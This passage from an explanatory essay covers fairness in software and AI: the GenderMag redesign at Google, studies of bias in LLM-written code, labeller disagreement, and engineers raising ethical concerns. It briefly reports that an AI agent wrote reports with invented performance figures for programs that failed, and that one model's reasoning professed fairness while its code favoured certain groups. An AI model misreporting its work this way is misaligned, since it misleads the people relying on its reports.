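The formal training available at these workplaces mostly taught computational methods, or how to use a toolkit and comply with the company's own review process. Both practitioners and educators wanted more about how AI systems harm people in practice, but this could conflict with the organisation's priorities. People who wanted to understand discrimination often had to read about it on their own.

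Madaio and colleagues recruited practitioners who already had some experience of responsible AI, so other programmers have probably learned less. Most practitioners in the study had not learned about responsible AI through computer science degrees. The researchers cite a review of nearly 200 university courses on AI and machine learning, in which only 12% of the syllabuses mentioned any ethics-related topic, usually in the last few weeks of the course.

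Evaluations of courses that teach ethics tend to measure what teachers cover or what students say about themselves. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) reviewed syllabuses and found that they regularly exposed students to several perspectives, but often lacked explicit objectives for applying ideas about justice to technical work. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025) asked students whether a course had prepared them to take part in public discussions about AI. One student wrote that the examples in the problem sets had encouraged them to examine the assumptions behind a model.

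A teacher could measure more than this by giving students one flawed dataset before the course and a different one afterwards, then testing the models they build. The experiment on 400 engineers tested the effect of a single short paper in a similar way, as part of graded homework, so the method is practical.

### GenderMag: questions about an imaginary user

GenderMag is a procedure for finding parts of a program that work less well for women. Margaret Burnett and colleagues, many of them at Oregon State University, developed it from research on how men and women tend to use technology. A team using it works through a task on screen while imagining how a particular user would approach it.

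The imaginary user is called a persona. The two most common are Abi, whose traits are more common among women, and Tim, whose traits are more common among men.

| Trait | Abi | Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Uses technology to get a task done | Enjoys technology for its own sake |
| Handling information | Gathers it thoroughly before acting | Picks out what looks useful and acts on it |
| Confidence with computers | Lower | Higher |
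| Attitude to risk | Avoids it | Accepts more of it |
| Learning new software | Prefers step-by-step instructions | Experiments |

The differences are averages, so many men resemble Abi and many women resemble Tim. Neither way of working is better, but software often suits Tim's.

A typical session works as follows:

1. The team chooses a task, such as changing a password, and lists the smaller goals and individual actions it requires.
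2. The team gives the persona a suitable job and background, while keeping the five traits.
3. At each smaller goal, the team asks whether Abi would see it as a step towards finishing the task.
4. Before each action, the team asks whether Abi would know what to do.
5. After each action, the team asks whether Abi would know that she had done the right thing and was making progress.
6. Whenever the answer is "no" or "maybe", the team writes down why and which of the five traits is involved.

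The team can then repeat the session with Tim. The questions are useful because the team must answer them at every step. A programmer who knows in general that some users avoid risk might never consider how those users will interpret a button marked "Save".

### What happened at Google

That button was part of a real case, which Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues (2024) describe in *GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women*. Google's programmers check each other's work in a program called Critique. Its Suggest Edit feature lets a reviewer propose a change directly in the code, and the author can accept the change with one click. But reviewers could reach the feature only by opening a file on a separate page and clicking a small pencil icon.

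In 2019 a team at Google spent about three and a half hours on GenderMag sessions and two days on a new design. They recorded 21 problems for Abi and nine for Tim. For example, the manual's first step was to click the pencil button, which was not on the main page. Another problem was that a cautious user might think "Save" would change the author's code permanently. The team fixed ten of the problems. They put a clearly labelled button in both places where people read code, gave the feature its own help page and changed "Save" to "Save suggestion".

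Murphy-Hill and colleagues then compared people who started using Critique in the 34 months before the change with people who started in a 34-month period after it. They counted how many comments each person wrote before first using Suggest Edit. Because many people had not used it by the end of the period, the researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates the chance that someone who has not yet found the feature will find it next. The last two rows of the table compare that chance with that of men using the old design, after adjusting for job and seniority.

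| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 21,109 | 31,646 |
| Found the feature during the period | 23% | 35% |
| Median number of comments before first use, among those who found it | 37 | 5 |
| Men's chance of finding it at any given point | 1.00 | 2.37 |
| Women's chance of finding it at any given point | 0.82 | 2.40 |

Under the old design, women were 18% less likely than men to find the feature at any given point. Under the new one, this difference disappeared, and both were about 2.4 times as likely to find it as men had been before. Women's chance rose more than men's, to 2.9 times what it had been (2.40 ÷ 0.82).

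These figures come from thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs, whereas earlier evidence came mostly from small laboratory studies. But the researchers could not assign people to the two designs at random, so something else may have changed between the periods. For example, the code-sharing website GitHub introduced a similar feature in late 2018, so later recruits may have been more likely to look for one at Google. The researchers used seniority as a rough measure of earlier exposure to such a feature.

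Murphy-Hill and colleagues also didn't compare GenderMag with an ordinary review of the same screens. Moving a hidden button into plain view might have closed the gap whatever the team's reason for moving it. They reply that the problem only seems obvious in hindsight, and that GitHub's version was also behind an obscure icon. The study is good evidence that the redesign helped, but weaker evidence that the team needed gender research to think of it.

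Still, it shows how a company can use expertise that its own builders lack. Researchers had studied how men and women use software, and the personas and questions let a team apply that research without repeating it or relying on a female colleague to speak for all women. The team did have some help from a GenderMag specialist, who had given a training session at Google six months earlier.

### Why an unfair decision rule is harder to fix

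Suggest Edit had a usability problem, which was easier to solve than an unfair decision. Nobody lost anything when women found the button sooner, and men found it sooner too. But when a hospital has a fixed number of places in a nursing program, admitting more patients from one group means turning away patients from another. The Google team also agreed on what success meant, while people who compare decisions across groups have to choose between fairness metrics that conflict.

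The fault was also visible to anyone who went through the task slowly enough. But a team that went through the health-cost algorithm with a sick Black patient as the persona would have seen only her risk score, which would not have looked wrong by itself.

A team could instead ask questions at each design choice. For a label, it might ask why a seriously ill person could have a low value. In the health-cost case, a useful answer would have been that the person couldn't get to appointments. People who understand discrimination would have to write these questions, just as GenderMag's developers relied on gender research for Abi's traits. Someone would then have to test whether the questions led teams to choose better labels, since the Google result does not show this.

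### When an AI system writes the code

Programmers increasingly ask large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write code. A programmer who does this may never choose the inputs to a decision rule herself. In that case, her training can affect the result only through what she asks for and how carefully she checks the code.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write functions that assess people from a few facts about them. They ran each function on a dataset, changed one trait of each person, such as sex, and ran it again. They called a function biased if this changed the result for more than 10% of people. Of the functions that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, 78% were biased by sex, 99% by age and none by race. Of those that predicted reoffending, 74% were biased by sex,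 82% by age and 7% by race.

When Chen and colleagues told the model to use every available fact to judge credit risk, 62% of the functions were biased by sex, compared with 21% when they let it choose the relevant facts. A programmer could therefore avoid some bias just by not telling the model to use everything in a spreadsheet.

Language models use sensitive traits such as race, sex and age even more often when they write code that trains a predictive model. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten language models to solve the same tasks either with simple if-then rules or by training a model. Sensitive traits were inputs in about 59% of cases with simple rules and about 88% with trained models. The language models were still selective. Llama 3.3, for instance, included 89% of the sensitive traits but only 11% of irrelevant traits such as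 favourite colour.

Bui and colleagues treated the use of a sensitive trait as a risk of discrimination and did not measure the predictions themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes treat women more fairly if it is given their gender. But that takes deliberate design, and none of the code in a sample that Bui and colleagues checked by hand used sensitive traits to make predictions fairer.

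### Asking an AI system to be fair

A programmer who has learned to care about bias might add "be fair" when she asks a language model for code. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this on 343 tasks, such as writing a function that decides whether someone is suitable to be a journalist. The function should consider the person's degree and communication skills, but in one case a model wrote code that rejected transgender people. The table shows the percentage of working programs whose answer changed with a trait that should have been irrelevant.

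| Model | No fairness instruction | Told to think step by step and ensure fairness | Also told that it is a fair and impartial developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| Google's codechat-bison | 40.1% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| CodeLlama | 28.3% | 25.7% | 25.1% |

The longer instruction made the code more biased for three of the four models, which shows that asking for fairness can increase bias. Rabbi and colleagues think such instructions bring out the stereotypes a model learned in training, but their experiment does not test that explanation.

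Specific instructions work somewhat better than general ones. Bui and colleagues found that a general request to avoid biased code had little effect, while telling the model not to use sensitive traits and to think step by step reduced the use of those traits the most. To write that instruction, a programmer needs to know which traits are a problem for the task.

In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) measured models built by two AI agents, which write, run and revise code on their own. They asked the agents to build software that detects skin cancer in photographs, using four versions of the request. The first did not mention fairness, the second added "Be fair towards skin tone", the third asked for a minimal gap in performance between light and dark skin, and the last also suggested methods for achieving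 this.

When asked only to be fair, an agent called AIDE never wrote a program that read the skin tone column. When the request described the gap, three of its seven programs measured it and tried to reduce it. When the request suggested methods, all seven did, often by giving more weight to photographs of less common skin tones. But the results were no fairer, because the programs often did little better than chance on the darkest skin, and reweighting did not correct this. Human experts wrote programs that were more accurate and fairer.

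Richter and colleagues also found that faults in AIDE's software sometimes stopped every program in a run from working. The agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures, so a builder who asked for fairness and read only the report could have approved a model that did not exist.

### Reasoning first, and checking afterwards

Models that reason in writing before they code may produce less biased code, without any mention of fairness. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on decisions about hiring, college admission and medical treatment. On average, reasoning cut the share of biased programs from 64% to 40%.

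Much of this improvement came from CodeLlama, Llama 2 and the largest Qwen3 model. Reasoning reduced bias most in these three models, but their code also became much worse, with the largest falls in quality as scored by a standard checking program. Code that barely works may contain fewer biased rules only because it contains fewer rules overall. For the other six models, the average share of biased programs fell only from 60% to 52%.

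As with people, good reasoning by an AI system did not guarantee good code. In one example, a model wrote that it should be careful not to disadvantage certain groups, then gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority. A programmer who read only the reasoning would have missed the extra point.

Rabbi and colleagues had more success with a procedure that divides the work between several AI agents. All of the agents ran on the same model, GPT-3.5, but each had its own job:

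1. One agent reads the task and lists the facts the decision needs, such as income for a student grant. It treats everything else about the person as off limits.
2. Another agent writes the code from this list.
3. A reviewer looks for any use of a forbidden fact and any failure to use a required one.
4. A repairer rewrites the code, and the review starts again, for up to three rounds.

The share of biased programs fell from 48.4% to 16.9% after three rounds of repairs. The programs also used the relevant facts more often. Bias by employment status fell less, from 22.2% to 16.6%, perhaps because the reviewing agent also assumed that a person's job was relevant.

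By contrast, telling every agent in a different team to consider fairness seemed to make things worse, raising the share from 24.5% to 31.1%. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that each agent left the problem to the others. The researchers ran each task only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The experiments on AI-written code used models well behind the best available in late 2026, and newer ones may follow fairness instructions better. But a more capable model would not remove the main limit of this procedure, which checks only whether code uses forbidden facts. The reviewer would have had no reason to object to the health-cost algorithm, because it did not use race, and a customer who asked for a prediction of medical spending would have listed past spending as a required fact.

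## Do experts and people with lived experience label and test differently?

Someone usually has to label examples before a model can learn from them. To build a hate speech filter, a company pays people to read thousands of posts and mark the hateful ones, and the filter learns to copy their judgement. Testers do similar work later, when they try to get a finished model to produce something harmful and then judge its answers. Labellers and testers also help build the product, although many of them never see it.

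Labelling and testing allow the clearest comparison of identity, lived experience and study, because many people can judge the same item. If a sociologist and a crowd worker (someone who does small online tasks for pay) disagree about the same post, a difference in what they read cannot explain the disagreement. Researchers can also collect hundreds of judgements in the time an engineer takes to build one algorithm.

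### What agreement between labellers measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. It misleads when one label is rare. Suppose two people each mark 5% of posts as hateful, choosing at random. They will still agree on about 90% of posts, because both leave most posts unmarked. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa does this for two labellers:

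κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups.

Labellers may disagree because someone was careless or the instructions were unclear, but also because they know different things or differ on what counts as harmful. One reader may recognise a phrase from a campaign against migrants where another sees an ordinary complaint about housing, and neither has made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that labellers disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, labellers disagreed only about severity, with some choosing "hate speech" and others "offensive".

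Whether disagreement between labellers is a fault depends on what the dataset is for. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, accepts a single label where the instructions set out one interpretation for everybody, but finds a single label counterproductive where the aim is to record a range of opinion. More than half of the datasets surveyed do not report who the labellers were, and 48 use a simple majority to settle disagreements.

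### Activists and crowd workers

Zeerak Waseem published one of the first comparisons in 2016. Crowd workers and a group of feminist and anti-racist activists labelled 6,909 tweets for racism and sexism. The crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) notes that this happened even though both groups had received training. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better than those trained on the crowd workers' labels.

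This finding contradicts critics who expect training in discrimination to make people see racism everywhere. Still, a classifier can score well because its labels are consistent, even if they are wrong. The activists also had political commitment and perhaps personal experience as well as study, so the comparison does not show which of these made the difference.

### Readers who knew the neighbourhood

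A project at Columbia University tried to build software that detects aggression and grief in tweets by young people with gang ties in Chicago, so that outreach workers could step in before anyone was hurt. As Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, they hired two young men who had left gangs, one Black and one Latino, to interpret 185 tweets.

At first the men did not think of their knowledge as expertise, and they left out things they assumed everyone knew. They learned to spell these out by working alongside people who did not know the area. They explained, for example, that clapping hands could stand for a shooting, and that a writer might call marijuana by the name of someone he claimed to have killed. They sometimes disagreed because their experiences differed.

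Their interpretations helped the researchers build a program that identifies the parts of speech in these tweets. It was 89.8% accurate, compared with 81.5% for an existing Twitter tool. The researchers designed the new program for this group's language, so some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from the two men's interpretations.

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022) compared the labels of two Black Chicagoans, one of them an outreach worker, with those of two social-work students, one Black and one White. Both pairs labelled 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. The students studied local history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 Twitter users and practised on 100 posts. The Chicagoans received no definitions, because the researchers wanted to learn how they understood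 the terms.

| Aggression | Two students | Two Chicagoans |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets each person labelled aggressive | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% |
| Tweets on which the pair agreed | 94.3% | 86.6% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.6% | 71.7% |
| Kappa, from the two rows above | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The students agreed with each other more often, but mostly because they rarely saw aggression. In about 95% of the cases where the two groups disagreed about aggression, the Chicagoans were the ones who had seen it.

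Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The Chicagoans could tell the difference between "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, and "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Gestures made no significant difference to whether the students labelled a tweet aggressive, so Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-experts would probably not have shown that gestures matter. One of the students was Black, so being Black did not supply this knowledge either.

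Local knowledge mattered much less for the other two labels, on which the groups agreed closely. Values may also explain part of the gap in labeling aggression. Patton and colleagues suggest that the Chicagoans erred on the side of caution because a missed threat could cost the life of someone they knew, while the students may have been reluctant to reinforce a stereotype of Black teenagers. The researchers did not check the labels against later violence, so the study cannot show which group was more accurate.

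### Measuring beliefs as well as identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were, then asked the raters about their views. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearwords.

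The table shows the share of variation in offensiveness ratings of the prejudiced posts that is associated with each trait. For beliefs and politics, this share is the square of the reported correlation. For gender and race, it is an estimate based on group sizes and the gap in ratings between groups.

| Trait of the labeller | Who rated the posts as more offensive | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
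| Racist beliefs | People who scored lower | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | People who scored higher | 20% |
| Politics | Liberals | 14% |
| Gender | Women | 2% |
| Race | Black labellers | 1% |

Black labellers gave these posts an average rating of 3.85 on a five-point scale, and White labellers gave them 3.59. Only 13% of the labellers were Black, which limits how much of the total variation race could explain, but race would still explain only about 2% if the two groups were the same size.

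Race may still matter. The shares overlap because beliefs differ between groups. If being Black makes someone more likely to think that hate speech does harm, part of the effect of race will appear in the table as an effect of belief. The belief questions and the task also partly measure the same opinion, since someone who denies that racial inequality exists will naturally see less racism in a post that complains about the treatment of White people.

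Filters for toxic language often wrongly flag African American English. Sap and colleagues expected White labellers to find the dialect more offensive than Black labellers did, but found no significant difference. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated those in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Recruiting more Black labellers without asking what they think of the dialect might therefore do little to stop a filter from penalising it. Sap and colleagues suggest including labellers who speak the dialect or understand that its typical words are not toxic in themselves.

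### Matching testers to the groups concerned

"Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a language model. In each conversation, the person tried to make the model break a particular rule. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. People from the targeted group then judged most of these conversations, and people outside it judged some for comparison.

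| Rule | Outsiders who said the model broke it | Members of the targeted group who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant. For the two rules together, the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Neither fits the 41% rates it gives for the rules separately, so the comparison in its text, 45% against 30%, probably exaggerates the gap.

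Members of the targeted group objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's hateful statement. A company that used only one group would therefore miss some of what the other noticed.

Half of the attacks on each group came from its own members. Weidinger and colleagues had thought that these attackers might know the relevant stereotypes better, but they were no more successful than other attackers at making the model break the rules. The detailed instructions may have left attackers less room to use what they knew. Lived experience did affect how people judged the model's answers in this study.

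Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person, matched in the same way, read both explanations and added a rating. Some of these disagreements were about how to interpret the instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. Clearer instructions could settle those, whoever the labellers are.

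Labellers do not always judge posts about their own group more strictly than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian labellers did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Members of a group can also disagree about a word. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* examines slurs that their targets now use among themselves, and argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides the variety of views inside a community.

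### How a majority vote can cancel out diverse recruitment

Suppose ten people label a post, and two of them belong to the group it targets. Those two and one of the others flag it as harmful, so a majority vote records it as harmless. A filter trained on that label will treat the post like one that nobody flagged. Although the company recruited a diverse set of labellers, the post has the same label it would have had without the two from the targeted group.

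Recruiting a few more members of the group would not help. If members always flag the post and one in eight of the other labellers does, members must make up more than 43% of the labellers for a majority to flag it. With ten labellers, that means five people. Few companies could recruit that many from every group that a post might target, so most would have to change how they combine votes.

| Rule | Calculation | What the dataset records |
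|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 of 10 votes | Harmless |
| Keep the share of votes | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% of labellers saw harm |
| Give each group equal weight | (100% + 12.5%) ÷ 2 = 56% | Harmful |
| Send the post to an arbitrator if most of the targeted group flags it | 2 of 2 votes | The arbitrator's decision |

Giving groups equal weight can lead to mislabelled posts, because two people are a very small sample. Suppose only 40% of the group's members would object to a certain kind of post. Two members chosen at random would both object 16% of the time, and this rule would then record the post as harmful even though most of the group would not object to it. Companies could reduce such errors by hiring more labellers from the group or by using an arbitrator.

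*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on labelling, describes the majority vote as "a site of discrimination" and discusses deliberation as an alternative, in which labellers give reasons before anyone settles on a label. Someone still has to choose the rule for deciding the final label, as with the voting weights for the food charity in Pittsburgh. The choice depends partly on the product. False alarms matter more, for example, on a platform that deletes flagged posts automatically than on one that sends them to a person for review.

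### Experts, crowds and AI models

Builders can also have an AI model do the labelling, which is cheaper than paying people. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared how AI systems and disabled people rated 200 social media comments. On the 175 comments that were prejudiced against disabled people, three commercial toxicity filters gave an average score of 2.46, while disabled raters gave 7.07 on a ten-point scale.

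Language models other than Llama also rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did. But when asked specifically about prejudice against disabled people, GPT-4, Claude and Llama gave higher scores than the disabled raters, especially to harmless comments. An AI labeller could therefore miss abuse when asked about toxicity and flag harmless comments when asked about prejudice. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

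*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared an AI model's labels with those of a crowd and an expert. The expert labelled 120 items from TikTok for hostility to immigrants without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them and with the AI model on 75.8%. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the items where the crowd was unanimous, but only 71.8% of those where it was split.

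These results suggest saving experts for the posts that the crowd disagrees about, but this works only if the crowd knows enough to disagree. The students in the Chicago study missed the meaning of hand gestures as a group, so their agreement would have hidden the mistake. Patton and colleagues found a partial remedy. After training on about 50 tweets that both groups had labelled, a simple program could use the objects in an image to predict, much better than chance, where students and Chicagoans would disagree. A company could have experts label a small random sample first, then use such a program to choose which other posts to send them.

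A majority vote can also make crowd workers seem more like experts than they are individually. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), experts agreed with each other more often than crowd workers did about whether comments inappropriately targeted someone (kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.36). Combining the crowd workers' votes smoothed out their differences and brought the result closer to the experts' labels.

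Some researchers ask an AI model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an older Black woman, hoping to get diverse labels without diverse labellers. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) found that such personas in Llama 2 did not correspond directly to human labellers. One likely reason is that a persona description contains too little information to predict what a real person would say.

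### How far identity predicts a judgement

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how much information such a description contains. They used 147,297 labels from 2,614 people on five tasks, including rating how offensive or polite a text was. They trained a language model to predict each person's labels and varied the information it received about that person.

Age, gender, race and education improved predictions of a person's labels when the model had already seen other labels from that person. An arbitrary identification number improved them much more, because it let the model learn each person's labeling habits. For new people, the demographic details added almost nothing. Orlikowski and colleagues found that these details had helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model could use the combination to identify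 the individual.

One person's habits can also look like a group difference. If one older man labels 500 posts and finds nearly all of them offensive, older men may look strict as a group. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language, accounting for each labeller's overall strictness. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no labeller trait had a clear effect by itself.

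Some labeller traits did affect ratings of certain content. In one dataset, hateful words affected the ratings of older labellers more strongly. In another, women seemed to give higher ratings to posts with slurs about prostitution. The method discards small and uncertain effects, so it may have missed others.

Other studies do find group differences. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that ethnicity and gender consistently help explain posts that polarise labellers. Average effects can still be small, since most posts do not polarise labellers. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), 92% of the variation in labels for sexism came from the tweets, but ethnicity still had a significant effect.

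Which group labels more strictly can also depend on the material. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that people further to the right were slightly more likely to label posts about US elections as hate speech, whereas Sap and colleagues found that conservatives saw less racism in anti-Black posts. A company therefore cannot assume that one kind of labeller will be stricter about everything.

Lived experience may also have little effect unless people think about it while they work. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate the harm in ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the other half's. However, a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more, so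 it could have missed a modest effect.

Before labelling, 60 participants had a short conversation with an AI model about their own lives and received a written summary of it. They rated the posts' harm at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.78 for everyone else, and agreed with each other less. The difference was larger among people without direct experience of the topic, who often drew on other parts of their lives, such as their class or where they grew up. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and the AI model's summary may have influenced how they saw their own experience.

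These studies suggest that race or gender alone only weakly predicts how someone will judge a typical post. Beliefs predict judgements better, though partly because the questions about beliefs resemble the task. Knowledge can matter a great deal, but only for content that requires it, as the hand gestures did. None of the studies measured identity, beliefs and knowledge in the same people, so nobody yet knows how much of identity's effect would remain after accounting for the other two. An employer who needs particular knowledge can test for it by asking applicants of any background to explain a sample of the posts they would label.

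## Can people who see a fairness problem get it fixed?

Advocates of diverse teams and advocates of expertise both expect certain people to notice problems that others miss. But noticing a problem helps only if someone fixes it. Amsterdam's welfare council, for example, told the city to drop its fraud model twenty months before the city did so.

Suppose a company's products have 100 fairness problems. Its staff notice 50 of them and raise 60% of those with a manager, who approves repairs for 30% of the problems raised. The company then repairs 9 problems (100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3). The table shows what happens if staff notice more problems, if managers approve more repairs, or both. All the figures are invented.

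| | Managers approve 30% | Managers approve 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice 50 problems | 9 repaired | 18 repaired |
| Staff notice 80 problems | 14 repaired | 29 repaired |

A more observant team adds about 5 repairs under reluctant managers and about 11 under willing ones. So a company that listens to its staff has more to gain from hiring people who notice problems.

### One engineer, two concerns

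For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers about ethical concerns they had had at work and interviewed 21 of them. One interviewee had raised two concerns, with very different results.

He reported a fault in software that simulated construction cranes. After several widely publicized crane accidents, everyone was anxious about getting the simulations right. The company investigated and traced the fault to a data entry error.

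On another project, a client wanted software that would round down a property's GPS coordinates when checking whether it qualified for insurance. Rounding moves the property on the map. Dropping everything after the second decimal place of the latitude, for example, can shift a house by up to 1.1 km. The engineer realised that the feature would wrongly deny some people cover, so he suggested a third answer besides yes and no, for properties so close to a boundary that someone should check them.

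He had technical skill, a practical solution, and lived experience, having lost belongings in a flood himself. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

Both concerns were about accuracy, but the company already wanted its crane simulations to be correct, while the client had asked for the rounding. Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged an organisation's goals. Fixing a bug usually suits everyone, but changing a feature means questioning a manager or client, and some concerns cannot be resolved by changing the software. An engineer at a payday lender thought the whole business was unethical but felt he could not say so, because he would be asking the founders to close the company.

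The health-cost algorithm is an intermediate case. With a better label, the product could stay, but it would select patients who account for less of the total spending. An employee who proposed the change might therefore have had to persuade customers who wanted to save money.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns to describe, so their study cannot show how often companies ignore such concerns. The largest groups of concerns involved military work, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Most concerns were not about unfair algorithms, and only three respondents described a product that might worsen inequality. Still, the insurance case shows that someone can understand a problem and propose a fix without being able to get it adopted.

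Many developers may not resist at all. In a survey of 421 developers reported in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that monitors citizens. The question was hypothetical, and people might act differently if a manager asked them to do it.

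### What helps an engineer win

Some engineers succeeded by giving a reason other than their real concern. One researcher feared that software for identifying people in photographs would lead to bias and surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it and suggested software that only checks whether two photographs show the same person. They agreed. This tactic works only when the fairer choice is also cheaper or easier, and the managers may learn nothing about the original problem.

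The law can also give companies a reason to fix a fairness problem. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a US company that scores job applicants. The company leaves applicants' distance from work out of its scores because neighbourhoods differ in racial make-up, so using distance could break employment law. However, it still reports the distance to some clients, who could use it themselves.

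Engineers can also refuse to do the work. One told a manager at a hospital software company to discipline or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. Another engineer left a project that aimed to identify customers likely to take on debts they could not sustain, and he believed the project could not continue without his skills. But a third person who turned down work learned that the company had hired someone else.

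Interviewees found it easier to risk objecting if they had savings, parents who could help or no dependants. People on employer-sponsored visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and cannot quickly find another. An immigrant might therefore be the first to notice that a product fails immigrants, but the least able to push for a fix.

Some respondents found it easier to speak up where people trusted each other, but others hesitated because their boss was friendly. One interviewee said that working remotely had made it easier to challenge his manager, because he cared less about the manager's opinion.

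### Getting colleagues to understand the problem

In many companies, the person who notices a fairness problem needs help from colleagues with different training. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of collaboration in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, through interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies. The participants, who had all worked on fairness with people in other roles, included data scientists, designers, product managers and specialists in particular subjects.

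Data scientists tended to judge a model by its outputs. Designers and product managers knew more about how it affected users, but often could not turn that knowledge into a test an engineer could run. For example, a designer might learn from interviews that a product treats some users badly but not know which error rate to compare. A company can therefore fail to measure a harm even when it employs someone who understands the harm and someone who could measure it.

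Some participants brought these kinds of knowledge together themselves. One product manager turned regular team meetings into sessions where everyone examined the model's false positives and false negatives and discussed what they meant for the product. A data scientist and user researchers wrote a glossary that explained fairness metrics through examples from their health-care service. An engineer at a small consultancy used her spare time to write a short course on fairness, which the company then gave to all new employees.

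Participants often had to quantify a problem before technical colleagues would take it seriously. One manager began scoring models from 1 to 10, giving low scores to those without any fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Another found that a calculated gap between groups persuaded data scientists, but worried that the number left out much of the harm. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), based on 75 interviews with people who work on technology, similarly found that some ethics practices gained legitimacy by being automated and quantified.

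Because of this preference for numbers, a deaf employee who says from her own experience that a product is humiliating to use may need a colleague to design a study before anyone acts, even if the problem is serious. But the demand for numbers can be reasonable, because measurement can show whether a problem affects many people and whether a fix has worked.

### Adding questions to a form that teams must complete

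A data scientist in the study by Deng and colleagues wrote a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias. The company repeatedly refused to adopt it, but did require every team to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching a product. A colleague suggested adding the fairness questions to that form. The two of them won the privacy team's support, and product teams then had to answer the fairness questions to launch. People from other teams began to ask how they could work on fairness.

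Deng and colleagues call this "piggybacking". It gave staff with little authority a way to reach every product team, but they still depended on the privacy team's goodwill. Every participant who used privacy procedures this way worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and smaller companies may have no such procedures.

A form also can't make a team act on its answers. The team could report a gap between groups and launch the product anyway, unless someone has the power to stop it. Deng and colleagues did not examine whether the extra questions changed any products.

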